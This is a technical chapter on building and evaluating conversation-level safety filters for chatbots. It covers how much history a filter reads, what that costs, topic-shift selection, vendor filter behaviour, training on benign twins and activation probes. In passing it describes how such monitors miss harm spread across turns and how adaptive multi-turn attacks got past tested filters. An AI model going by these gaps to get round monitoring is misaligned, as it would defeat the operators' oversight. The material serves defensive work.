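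## Choosing how much of the conversation the filter reads

A filter that reads only the last exchange misses insults that depend on earlier turns, but one that reads the whole session can overlook them among unrelated text. Between these extremes, a filter can read the last few exchanges, a compressed version of the session, or turns selected by topic. The choice determines which kinds of misses the filter can avoid and greatly affects how much it costs to run.

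### The options applied to the slug conversation

Assume that the user in the slug conversation spends four exchanges on slugs, so that the whole session has six.

| What the filter reads | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Reply alone | Advice to clear something out before it multiplies |
| Last exchange | The same advice, about "the ones next door" |
| Last four exchanges | Three exchanges about slugs, then the last exchange |
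| Full session | The Veldanian neighbours, the slugs and the advice |
| The user's messages only | The neighbours, the slugs and "the ones next door", but no advice |
| The user's messages and the latest reply | The neighbours, the slugs, "the ones next door" and the advice |
| Turns selected by topic | At best, the opening message, one exchange about slugs and the last exchange |

Reading the last four exchanges may be worse than reading only one. The three exchanges about slugs make the reply look even more like gardening advice, so the filter could become more confident in the wrong verdict. A window of six exchanges would solve the problem here, but the user could have talked about slugs for longer. The longest cases in the test set planned earlier have 20 exchanges of filler, so a window would need to hold 22 exchanges to include the target.

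The next table covers all four kinds of miss. "Yes" means the input contains the evidence, though the filter may still fail to use it.

| | Plain harm, late | Harm by reference | Harm spread over replies | Scattered warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last exchange | Yes | If the user's last message names the target | No | No |
| Last four exchanges | Yes | If the target is in the window | If all the parts are | If enough of the signs are |
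| Full session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's messages only | No | No | From the requests | Yes |
| User's messages and latest reply | Yes | If the user named the target | From the requests | Yes |
| Turns selected by topic | Yes | If the selection keeps the target | If it keeps all the parts | Rarely |

Reading the reply alone also causes avoidable false alarms. If someone receives an insult in a foreign language and asks for a translation, the chatbot's answer looks like an insult. The user's request makes it clear that the answer is a translation, which is one reason to read at least the whole exchange, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

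### What each option costs

Take a session of 20 exchanges with 300 tokens each, 50 in the user's message and 250 in the reply. The filter checks the session after every reply. If it reads the last exchange, it reads 20 × 300 = 6,000 tokens in total. If it reads the last four, the first three checks are shorter because there is less to read:

300 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 17 × 4) = 22,200

If it reads the full session, the input grows with every check:

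300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 300 × 210 = 63,000

Doubling the length of the session roughly doubles the cost of the first two options and quadruples that of the third.

Caching can remove most of this difference. Guard models that generate their verdicts as text, like a chatbot, process the input in order, so the intermediate results for each token depend only on the tokens before it. If the next input begins with the same text, the model can reuse the stored results and process only what is new. Older classifiers that read text in both directions cannot do this.

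| What the filter reads | Tokens read | Tokens newly processed with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Last exchange | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Last four exchanges | 22,200 | 20,400 |
| Full session | 63,000 | 6,000 |
| User's messages and latest reply | 15,500 | 6,000 |

With caching, reading the full session requires less than a third as much new processing as reading the last four exchanges. The four-exchange window drops its oldest exchange whenever a new one is added, so the input begins differently and the filter can't reuse the stored results. An engineer who wants a short window to save money should first check whether caching is available. Selecting turns by topic also limits caching, because when the selection changes, the filter can't reuse stored results from the first altered turn onwards.

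Even with caching, reading the full session takes storage and computation. The operator has to store results for every open session, and may delete them if the user takes a long break. The model must still relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Caching also doesn't reduce dilution. By the twentieth exchange, the filter is reading 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words. At about that length, Chen and colleagues found large losses for Llama Guard 3 and small ones for Qwen3Guard, so the best choice of input can depend on the filter.

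The figures above leave out the written policy, which guard models normally receive with every check. A policy of 1,000 tokens adds 20,000 tokens to every option. Without caching, checking the full session then means processing about three times as many tokens as checking only the last exchange, rather than ten and a half times as many. The policy is also the easiest part to cache if it comes first and never changes.

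Where caching is unavailable, the filter could read the last exchange after every reply and the full session after every fifth. That takes 6,000 + 15,000 = 21,000 tokens, slightly less than the four-exchange window, and covers the entire session. The drawback is that alerts from the full-session check can come up to four exchanges late. An alert about a user's state of mind may still be useful then, but the user will have read the insult about the neighbours. Running two checks also gives the filter two chances to raise a false alarm, so the engineer has to set their thresholds together.

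### Compressing the session to the user's messages

Chatbots usually write more than their users, so discarding their replies leaves the filter much less to read. In *Defensive M2S* (short for "multi-turn to single-turn"), Hyunjun Kim tested this approach with Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, each with about eight billion parameters. A program copies the user's messages into a single prompt, as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or lines that resemble Python code. Kim argues that harmful intent appears mainly in the user's messages, and that replies add many tokens but relatively little information about safety.

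Kim fine-tuned the models on 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe, with an average of 10.6 user messages. Some versions learned from full conversations and others from one type of list. The main test used 2,037 SafeDialBench dialogues. The figures are averages of three training runs:

| Recall (%) | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
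| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |
| Tokens per conversation | 3,020–3,231 | 173–176 | 174–177 | 285–288 |

Compressing the conversation with the hyphen layout raised Qwen3Guard's recall by 38.9 percentage points and cut its input by 94.6 per cent, from 3,231 tokens to 173. But this was the only one of the nine combinations of filter and layout in which compression raised recall. Llama Guard's recall fell by at least two thirds with every layout.

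Replacing the hyphens with numbers reduced Qwen3Guard's recall from 93.8 to 33.6 per cent, although both lists contain the same messages. Removing the replies therefore can't alone explain the improvement. When Qwen3Guard was trained on all three layouts together, its recall with hyphens was only 31.4 per cent. For some combinations of filter and layout, recall also varied widely between training runs. Nemotron's recall with hyphens was 42.6 per cent in one run and 90.1 per cent in another.

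Two details of the comparison make the best result less certain. Qwen3Guard with hyphens was trained with three different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, from the three used for every other combination. The paper gives no reason for the change. Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations was 54.9 per cent in all three runs, while Llama Guard's ranged from 65.8 to 91.5 per cent. The identical figures may mean that the repeated training runs did not produce different versions of Qwen3Guard, which is worth checking.

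The larger problem is that *Defensive M2S* reports no false-alarm rate alongside the 93.8 per cent. SafeDialBench has no harmless dialogues, so a model that flagged nearly everything would get a similar score. The only false-alarm rates are for Llama Guard, after a single training run, on a separate set of 102 hostile and 93 harmless conversations. It caught 98.0 per cent of the hostile conversations with every layout, and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in the hyphenated layout, one in the numbered layout and two in the Python-like layout. One false alarm in 93 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. Performance in practice is also hard to predict, because the same method with the same model caught 98 per cent of one set and about 24 per cent of the other.

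Kim also compares the compressed method, at 93.8 per cent, with the best model trained on full conversations, Nemotron, at 99.0 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and Kim concludes that the two match. But with only three runs of each, a test can easily miss a real difference of five points, so the result is not evidence that they are equally good.

The reported saving in training is even larger, from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000, a factor of 93. Most of this saving comes from assumptions about the alternative. About 7.3 million of the tokens go to generating chatbot replies, which an operator with conversation logs already has. The rest come from training on every conversation many times, cut off after the first exchange, then the second, and so on, while the compressed method uses each conversation once. If messages and replies were equally long and both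 methods used each conversation once, compression would halve the training text. The cut-off versions are also useful, because a live filter has to judge conversations before they are finished.

For an output filter, though, the main objection is that the method discards the chatbot's reply, which is the text the filter is supposed to judge. In the slug conversation, a better chatbot might answer "And the ones next door?" with "Why not invite them round for coffee?" The compressed input would be the same as for the insult, so the filter would give both replies the same score. It could flag the user for comparing neighbours to slugs, but judging the user's intent is the job of an input filter.

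*Defensive M2S* acknowledges that discarded replies may contain relevant context, such as a chatbot starting to comply with a harmful request. Sheta and colleagues' detector, which read only the user's messages, failed when the harm was in the replies.

Compression works better for scattered warning signs. It keeps the user's remarks about sleep, friends and records, with much less text between them. The list also keeps the requests for rhymes, comic noses and the rhythm of a chant, which are enough to reveal the taunting song.

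An output filter could read all the user's messages plus the full text of the latest reply. In the slug conversation, this input contains the neighbours, the slugs and the advice. The approach would fail if an earlier reply had introduced the target. Suppose the user asks who should give a speech at a wedding, the chatbot suggests the user's uncle, and ten exchanges later the user asks, "What's he like, then?" The user's messages would not mention the uncle. Kim did not test this arrangement. Given the results with hyphens and numbers, an engineer should expect to train and test the filter on the exact layout it will use.

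### Detecting shifts and selecting turns

A filter could also keep only the turns that are relevant to the last exchange. This requires a model that can detect topic shifts or judge which earlier turns are relevant. Sinha and colleagues tested both abilities at once by having each model classify a user's message and list the earlier turns relevant to it.

They scored the lists by over-carry, the share of topic changes at which the model listed at least one earlier turn, which was always an error in their set-up. The table shows a selection of the ten models on unannounced shifts:

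| | F1 for topic changes, questions and answers | Over-carry (%) | F1 for topic changes, personal chats | Over-carry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3 | 0.763 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6 | 0.703 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.4 | 0.713 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2 | 0.618 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.612 | 44.6 | 0.812 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2 | 0.548 | 94.5 |
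| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2 | 0.486 | 24.8 |

Personal chats were harder for the strongest models. People chatting about themselves return to their own lives and preferences even when the subject changes, so a new topic brings fewer new names and terms than a new factual question. Announcing the change reduced o3's over-carry on these chats from 30.9 to 17.6 per cent.

Detecting a topic shift and dropping earlier turns proved to be separate skills. GPT-4o-mini had the best detection score on personal chats, yet listed earlier turns as relevant at every change. Phi-4 was poor at detecting changes but rarely carried earlier turns over on the factual questions. An engineer who builds a selector from one of these models therefore has to test which turns it selects as well as how well it detects shifts.

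Models also got worse at detecting a shift the later it came. Detection declined rapidly in models without extended reasoning and more gradually in models with it, while over-carry varied without a clear trend. This is inconvenient for a filter, since engineers most want to drop unrelated text in long sessions.

These scores also favour selectors that leave out too much, which is the worse error for a filter. A selector that always returned an empty list would have an over-carry of zero. The researchers did not measure how often selectors left out a turn that mattered, because they had no reliable labels for which turns within a topic were necessary. Carrying over an irrelevant turn may confuse a chatbot's answer, whereas it gives a filter some extra text to read. But a filter that leaves out the turn naming the target cannot detect the insult, so an over-carry of 30 per cent might be acceptable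 if it means the filter keeps the turns it needs.

Newer models may detect abrupt topic changes more reliably, but that would not settle what to keep when a user returns to an old subject, a case the study's design excluded.

### What happens when the filter resets at each shift

Sinha and colleagues suggest a two-stage system to improve chatbots. A small classifier first decides whether the user has changed the topic. If so, a fixed rule discards all earlier turns. Otherwise, a second component selects turns from the current topic. They did not test this system, but it is a plausible design for a chatbot that answers factual questions.

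A filter could benefit from using the same rule. Suppose the chatbot had advised "Clear them out before they multiply" while discussing slugs. A filter whose input still included the messages about the Veldanian neighbours might take "them" to mean the neighbours and raise a false alarm. After a reset, it would read only the messages about slugs. Resetting also shortens the input, which should help the filter detect plain insults that appear late in a session.

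In the actual slug conversation, the filter discards the messages about the neighbours as soon as the user turns to slugs. When the user later asks, "And the ones next door?", the filter reads only the last exchange if the shift detector recognises another change of topic, and the slug messages as well if it doesn't. Either way, the messages about the neighbours are missing. A perfect shift detector would always cause this miss, while a poor one that overlooked the first change would have kept those messages.

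Resetting also makes it harder to detect harm spread over several replies, because the recipe and the football come between the rhymes, the nose and the chant. Scattered warning signs are by definition in different topics, so each reset removes the ones already seen. Resetting therefore helps with the one kind of miss that needs no context and makes the other three worse.

A filter's selector should look for whatever the last exchange refers to, regardless of where topics begin and end. "The ones next door" is close in meaning to "neighbours", so an ordinary search for similar text might find the opening message. The same search would be less likely to find the worried user's remark about sleep, which has little in common with a question about a new home for a cat. Keeping all of the user's messages and selecting only among the chatbot's replies would avoid that problem, and in the example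 above the user's messages make up only a sixth of the text.

The engineer can test a selector separately from the filter, because the builder of a test conversation knows which turns contain the evidence. If the selector keeps the necessary turns in 80 per cent of cases, and the filter catches 90 per cent of cases when those turns are included, the two together will catch about 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. A filter that reads the full session and catches 75 per cent is then better, if it raises the same number of false alarms as the selector and filter together.

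### What a survey found about session-level checking

Published comparisons sometimes call a filter "session-level" when it reads much less than a session. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters designed to stop people from circumventing a chatbot's safeguards, and compares 13 versions. It defines session-level filters as those that follow the whole conversation, but the three it tests under this name are versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that read only the user's input and the chatbot's reply. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of adding the reply to the input than about the effect of adding a long history.

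Without a filter, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 22.7 per cent of 600 hostile prompts from a multi-turn dataset. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer on a five-point scale, and only answers with the highest score counted as harmful.

| Harmful answers that got through (%) | Filter reads the input | Filter reads the input and the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| WildGuard | 15.0 | 14.8 |
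| GuardReasoner | 14.3 | 10.7 |

Reading the reply helped GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, but made almost no difference to the other two. Llama Guard let nearly all the harmful answers through in both versions. In a harder test, a program adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies over several turns. The program succeeded 91 per cent of the time without a filter and 95 to 96 per cent with the three session-level filters. The filters probably did not cause the increase, since the program wrote new messages each time and pursued only 100 harmful aims, but they provided no visible protection.

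Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in false alarms. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent when it read the prompt alone and less than 5 per cent when it also read the reply. The other two filters improved as well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to context from the whole interaction, but these were single prompts, so the only added context was the reply. A harmless reply to an alarming prompt is good evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Operators would need to test for themselves whether ten earlier exchanges would reduce false alarms further or increase them.

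Reading the reply also takes more time, because the filter has to wait for the chatbot to write it. A filter that reads only the prompt can stop a harmful request before the chatbot starts writing. When the survey compared versions of the same filter, those that read the reply consistently caused longer delays than those that did not.

### What commercial filters read

An operator who buys a filter may not know how much of the conversation it reads. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a filter with Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the filter checks all the messages that the developer sends, but not the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the chatbot. If the developer marks specific passages in the messages, the filter checks only those, although some policies, such as a list of banned words,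 can still apply to unmarked text. AWS suggests marking passages as a way to check only the latest message.

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* likewise mentions that developers of conversational applications may need to leave out the history and check only the user's prompt. One reason could be that if a flagged message stays in the history, a filter that checks the entire history may block every later request too. But without the history, the filter would not see the neighbours in the slug conversation. It would be better to delete or replace the flagged message and keep the rest.

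A filter can also check every message without reading them together. It could find nothing wrong with any of the six exchanges about neighbours and slugs, and never connect them. AWS explains that Bedrock evaluates the input first and then, if the input passes, the chatbot's reply, but does not specify there whether the filter considers the input when judging the reply. Bedrock has another function, described in AWS's *Concepts*, that accepts a sequence of messages labelled by speaker and returns scores without blocking anything. It gives developers more control over the input, but they still have to find out whether earlier messages affect the score of a later one.

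Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* leaves a similar gap. It states that Azure OpenAI runs both the prompt and the reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It does not define how many earlier turns count as part of the prompt, or whether the classifiers judge the reply together with those turns. Microsoft recommends formatting the input so that the filter can distinguish between the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, because this improves detection.

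To find out whether a filter uses the conversation history, an engineer can send the slug conversation and its benign twin through the service and compare the results for the last reply. If the results are identical across several dozen such pairs, the filter probably ignores the history. It is better to compare scores than verdicts, because the history may affect a score without changing the verdict. On Azure, the engineer should also check the filter results for an error. If the filter is down or does not finish in time, Microsoft returns the reply unfiltered, and a tester could mistake this for a miss.

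Software between the chatbot and the filter can further reduce how much the filter reads. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that sends only the user's latest message to Bedrock's filter, which saves time and money in long conversations. Writer, a company whose customers can build chat applications without programming, checks only the last message in those applications. The bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* describes two AI plug-ins in Drupal, a system for running websites, that received the full history but skipped all the earlier messages without any warning.

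The operator should therefore record the exact text that reaches the filter. Bedrock can help, because its log of each check includes the number of characters the filter examined and the total it received. In AWS's example, the filter examined 39 of 72 characters because the developer had marked only the second of two sentences.

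## Training the filter on whole conversations

A filter that receives the whole session still has to learn how to use it. Training on whole conversations can teach this, but the filter may also learn new shortcuts, such as treating every long session or every change of topic as harmful.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

The crowdworkers who produced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset often began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers could already detect. Xu and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After that change, the workers wrote less offensive messages but drew more offensive replies from the chatbots. Three other workers then checked the labels.

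Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on these conversations together with older collections of single messages. They also trained a version on the same conversations cut down to single messages, which separates the benefit of the new material from the benefit of context:

| Training data | F1 for unsafe messages |
|---|---|
| Older single messages only | 60.7 |
| With Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, one message at a time | 78.3 |
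| With Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, including earlier messages | 80.8 |

The new material added 17.6 points, and the context added only 2.5. Context added more in DiaSafety, 13.4 points, because Sun and colleagues had selected replies that looked acceptable out of context.

Xu and colleagues also varied how many messages the classifier read, counting the one it was judging. These are F1 scores on their validation data:

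| | Tested on 1 message | Tested on 2 | Tested on 4 | Tested on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1 message | 76.6 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| Trained on 2 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Trained on 4 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| Trained on 6 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

The classifier trained on single messages scored about ten points lower when it was given six messages. Training on six messages more than made up the loss. Most of the benefit came from the message immediately before the one being classified, and six messages were no better than four. Four messages are only two exchanges, so this classifier would never have received the part about the neighbours in the slug conversation.

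The classifier also worked well in a live system. On 180 hostile dialogues, human judges found 55.0 per cent of the chatbot's replies acceptable without a filter, 87.2 per cent with a classifier trained on the older data, and 94.4 per cent with the one trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. In ordinary chat, the new classifier made the chatbot change the subject in 0.3 per cent of replies, compared with 2.6 per cent for the older one. None of these tests measured the effect of a topic shift.

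The collection would be risky training data for a filter that reads more of the conversation, because workers got better at provoking a chatbot as a session went on. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15 per cent with each message, or roughly fivefold between the second message and the fourteenth. A filter that reads the full session could learn to treat replies as suspicious just because they come late. This is less of a risk for a filter that reads only four messages, because it can't tell the eighth message from the fourteenth.

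Topic changes could also mislead the filter. About two thirds of the chatbots' messages came from systems designed to change the subject in response to unsafe text. Offers to talk about something else therefore often follow insults, and a filter could learn to treat the offer itself as a sign of unsafe text.

### Collecting and labelling the training conversations

The methods for building test conversations also work for training, as long as the engineer keeps the test cases out of the training data. The training data needs examples of all four kinds of miss, each paired with a similar but benign conversation from the same source, so that the filter can't learn to recognise the writer instead of the harm.

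The next step is to label every prefix, meaning the conversation from its first message up to and including a particular reply, which is all that a live output filter has to go on. Suppose the user in the slug conversation goes on to ask about train times in a seventh exchange and gets a harmless answer:

| Conversation up to | Latest reply in the harmful version | Latest reply in the benign twin |
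|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1, about the neighbours or their slugs | Safe | Safe |
| Exchanges 2 to 5, about the user's slugs | Safe | Safe |
| Exchange 6, about "the ones next door" | Harmful | Safe |
| Exchange 7, about train times | Safe | Safe |

If the whole session had a single label, the filter would learn that a conversation beginning with a complaint about Veldanian neighbours is harmful, and might flag it from the first reply. Without examples like the seventh exchange, the filter may learn to flag everything that comes after an insult.

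Conversations like the taunting song and the worried user's also need the session-level labels described earlier.

Splitting conversations into prefixes also produces many more training examples, most of them safe. A set of 2,000 conversations with 12 exchanges each has 24,000 prefixes. If half the conversations contain one harmful reply, only one prefix in 24 is harmful. The engineer can give the harmful prefixes more weight in training, but must then choose the threshold on data with a realistic mix of safe and harmful prefixes.

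A guard model that reads text in order can score the conversation at the end of each reply, so it can learn from every prefix in one pass instead of processing each one separately. The 20-exchange session in the earlier example would then require 6,000 tokens instead of 63,000. *Defensive M2S* trains on compressed conversations, which saves more tokens but gave unstable results.

### Removing the shortcuts

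Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, and 80 per cent of the harmful ones contain a topic shift but only 20 per cent of the harmless ones do. A filter that flags every session with a shift is then right 80 per cent of the time without having learned anything about harm. The remedy is to add harmless sessions with topic shifts as hard negatives until shifts are equally common in both groups, so that flagging every shift is right only half the time.

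The training set also needs harmful conversations that stay on one subject, or the filter could learn that such conversations are safe. Some of the harmless shifts should return to an earlier subject, as when a user says after a long talk about slugs, "Back to the neighbours. What should I bring to their barbecue?" Otherwise the filter may treat such returns as a warning sign. Both the harmful and the harmless conversations should include abrupt and gradual shifts.

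Length also has to be balanced, which is harder when prefixes are labelled. In the table above, no prefix shorter than six exchanges is harmful, but half of those with six are. A filter trained on many such pairs could learn that short conversations are safe. To prevent this, the engineer places the harm at different points, with some insults in the first exchange, and checks that the share of harmful prefixes is similar at every length.

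Balancing the topics means including every subject, nationality and occupation from the harmful conversations in harmless ones too. If Veldanians come up only as the target of insults, the filter may learn to flag any mention of them, even when a Veldanian mentions their nationality in a question about tax forms.

It makes sense to start training from an existing guard model and to include some single prompts and replies, so that the model stays accurate on them. A harmful case and its twin can go into the same batch, so that each training step adjusts the model to the difference between them. The engineer should also train a control version on the last exchanges alone, as Xu and colleagues did with single messages. If both versions perform equally well, the filter has improved because of the new examples but isn't using the history.

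Finally, the engineer tests the filter on topics that did not appear in training, keeping all versions of a case in either the training set or the test set. A filter that has learned to connect a reply with its target should still work when the topic changes from slugs to parking tickets, but one that has memorised which subjects tend to be harmful will fail.

### UniGuard

UniGuard trains a filter on the same risk in several forms. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations and as records of software agents at work. Together with the original prompts and replies, this gave 8,482 examples, which they used to train a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

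The conversations follow ten patterns, including one in which the user escalates gradually. The pattern closest to a topic shift is one in which harmless early context makes a later risky request look less suspicious. Each pattern has safe and unsafe versions. For gradual escalation, the paper lists 82 safe and 106 unsafe conversations, so a filter can't just learn that escalation means an unsafe outcome. Each label depends on what the chatbot does over the whole conversation. Individual prefixes have no labels, so the filter does not learn from this data when to act.

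Besides the usual training on labels, UniGuard uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing different versions of the same case in similar ways. For two versions i and p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ip / 0.07) / Σ_a exp(s_ia / 0.07) ]

where s is the similarity between the model's representations of two examples, and the sum covers the examples in the batch that the model compares with i. The loss is small when i is much more similar to p than to the rest. Examples with a different label count among the rest, so the model has to keep them apart.

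This could be useful for topic shifts. Training would pull together the versions of a harmful case with no shift, one shift and three shifts, and push their benign twins away. The filter would then learn directly to classify a conversation by its target and ignore the filler. Pham and colleagues did not try this.

On three benchmarks of agent records and unfamiliar policies, training raised the average F1 by 45.1 points. Without the contrastive loss, the average was 20.5 points lower. Leaving out the conversations reduced F1 by at most 0.34 points on any of the three, so the improvement came almost entirely from the other material. The 45.1-point gain is therefore not evidence of better conversation filtering. Conversations may still be useful for training, since none of the benchmarks isolates topic shifts or long chats.

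UniGuard's results include no separate false-alarm rate on harmless conversations, but they do include calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. An additional part of the training reduced this error. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which the model classified at least 80 per cent of the validation cases and passed the rest to a reviewer. With that threshold, it still classified 73 to 78 per cent of cases on the three benchmarks, compared with 34 to 42 per cent for a version trained without the additional part. F1 on the classified cases was lower, partly because they were no longer only the easy ones. A threshold that works on unfamiliar input is still valuable, because one set on short texts often fails on long ones.

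### BRACE

*Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes BRACE, a classifier that makes four predictions in order. It first identifies the conversation's topic, then marks words that indicate features such as intent to act, quotation or rejection. From these it estimates severity on a five-level scale, then predicts one of five harm types. The aim is to make the model use context when it interprets individual words. The final severity and type scores give 30 per cent weight to this chain and 70 per cent to direct predictions.

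The classifier learned from 42,000 dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish, and the main test used 9,000 more. Removing one component at a time from a version with 93 million parameters gave these results:

| | F1 for harm type | F1 for harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Full BRACE | 0.931 | 0.877 |
| Without the four-step chain | 0.830 | 0.877 |
| Without stored examples of each harm type | 0.867 | 0.825 |
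| Without the specialised sub-models for the harmful-or-harmless decision | 0.929 | 0.831 |

The chain raised the F1 for harm type by ten points but did not change how well the model recognised harm. Harmless dialogues also keep a type label (a harmless chat about gambling is labelled "gambling"), so the harm-type score largely measures whether the model identifies the subject. For a filter, the right-hand column matters more. About 60 per cent of the dialogues are harmful, so flagging every dialogue would give an F1 of about 0.75.

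A smaller experiment tested whether making the predictions in sequence helps. With the same extra labels, a model that made them in sequence reached an F1 of 0.909 for harm type, compared with 0.888 for one that made them side by side. A model without the chain reached 0.875. These results support making the predictions in sequence, but each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test examples.

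Yu and colleagues also ran a test much like the benign-twin test. They wrote 60 pairs of dialogues that end in the same message, with earlier turns that make one dialogue harmful and the other harmless. For instance, the speaker may endorse something in the harmful dialogue and report or oppose it in the harmless one. They tested seven models from their experiments, with and without the chain. The models judged both dialogues correctly in at most two of the 60 pairs. They flagged 55 to 72 per cent of the harmless dialogues and only 38 to 58 per cent of the harmful ones.

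In the later of two runs, the full sequential model gave the two dialogues in a pair different verdicts for ten of the 60 pairs. In nine of those ten, it flagged the harmless dialogue and passed the harmful one. The earlier turns affected the model's decisions, but almost never in the right direction. Yu and colleagues assigned the labels themselves without independent review, and 60 constructed pairs cannot represent ordinary use. Even so, a model that had learned to interpret context should have done far better.

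BRACE's training data may explain part of the failure. One source is Wikipedia comments, which are single texts rather than conversations. The main version also cut long dialogues to their last eight turns, which could remove an earlier mention of the target. The paper doesn't test topic shifts separately, but its paired test shows why engineers should not treat a high F1 on mixed dialogue data as evidence that a filter handles them.

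### Conversations with images

In a conversation that includes images, the target of an insult may appear only in one of them. The user might upload a photograph of the neighbours, discuss slugs, and then ask about "the ones in the picture". A text-only filter would miss the target even if it read every word.

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a filter that reads the images and the full dialogue. It judges the user and the chatbot separately under a written policy and gives a reason for each verdict. The training data started with 2,000 safe dialogues from an existing collection and 756 unsafe ones that language models generated by playing a hostile user against a chatbot. Because the safe and unsafe dialogues came from such different sources, a filter could learn to separate them by style.

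Huang and colleagues partly corrected this by adding conversations in which a language model had rewritten unsafe replies as acceptable ones, with the chatbot's side relabelled as safe. These gave the filter examples of good replies to bad requests, which should reduce false alarms when a chatbot refuses or redirects a user. They also added examples with the relevant rule removed from the policy and the label changed to safe, so that the filter had to use the policy instead of reacting to the subject. Neither addition supplies benign twins, since the user's messages stay the same.

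Huang and colleagues report that LLaVAShield outperformed existing moderation tools and general models on multi-turn dialogues. Each unsafe dialogue pursues one harmful aim, so the result applies to multi-turn conversations in general, not to topic shifts. The 330 test dialogues come from the same dataset as the training examples, so even a low false-alarm rate on them would be weak evidence of how often the filter would interrupt ordinary users.

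*SafeMT* uses a moderator that looks for harmful intent hidden in a dialogue and gives the chatbot the relevant safety rules, so the chatbot can still answer. The main evidence for it is that fewer multi-turn attacks succeed. That measure doesn't show how often the moderator makes a chatbot needlessly cautious, and it doesn't isolate the effect of topic shifts.

### Synthetic and human conversations

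Synthetic conversations are quick to produce and easy to control. A language model can write the same case with a topic shift at the third, ninth or twentieth exchange, then produce a matching twin for each version. Crowdworkers would take far longer and would rarely match the lengths as closely. The balanced set described above is hardly practical without generated text.

Control over generated conversations is never complete. Pham and colleagues gave the model a target label for each conversation and told it not to include words such as "unsafe" in the text. That removes the obvious clues, but a model might still write more abrupt endings or more formal users for one label than for another. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic examples may simplify real interactions. A filter trained and tested on text from the same generator can score well by learning patterns specific to that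 generator, so these results may not carry over to human conversations.

Human conversations can also be unrealistic. The people in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue were paid to provoke a chatbot, and those who succeeded on their first attempt were more likely to take further tasks, so the dataset over-represents skilled and persistent provocation. All the annotators were in the United States, so a filter trained on their judgements may miss insults that matter elsewhere.

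It is therefore best to train the filter mostly on synthetic conversations and test it on human ones. The engineer can run the old and new filters on the same human conversations, with thresholds set to give both the same false-alarm rate on ordinary sessions, and compare how many harmful replies each catches. If the new filter is better only on synthetic conversations, it has probably learned patterns specific to the generator.

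People can also find failures that the engineer did not think to generate. In an earlier project that Xu and colleagues built on, crowdworkers wrote messages to fool a classifier, and the developers retrained it on those messages. The classifier's F1 on these messages rose from 41.8 to 67.6, but its F1 on ordinary offensive messages fell from 88.0 to 83.7. For a conversation filter, the workers should also write harmless conversations that the filter wrongly flags. If they only look for harmful conversations that the filter misses, each round of retraining will push it towards flagging more.

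## Using the model's internal activations and a second, larger filter

A guard model has to process a conversation that the chatbot has already processed. An activation probe avoids this second pass by reusing numbers from the first. At every token, each layer of the chatbot produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, as the chatbot computes the next token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token.

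Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But the operator must have access to the activations, which is usually not possible when the chatbot runs on another company's servers. A new version of the chatbot also needs a new probe.

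The activations at each token depend on all the earlier tokens in the chatbot's input, so when the chatbot writes "Clear them out before they multiply", its activations may reflect that "them" means the Veldanian family, even if the probe scores only the tokens in that reply. This works only if the chatbot correctly interpreted what the user meant. If it still interpreted the question as being about slugs, the probe may not flag the reply.

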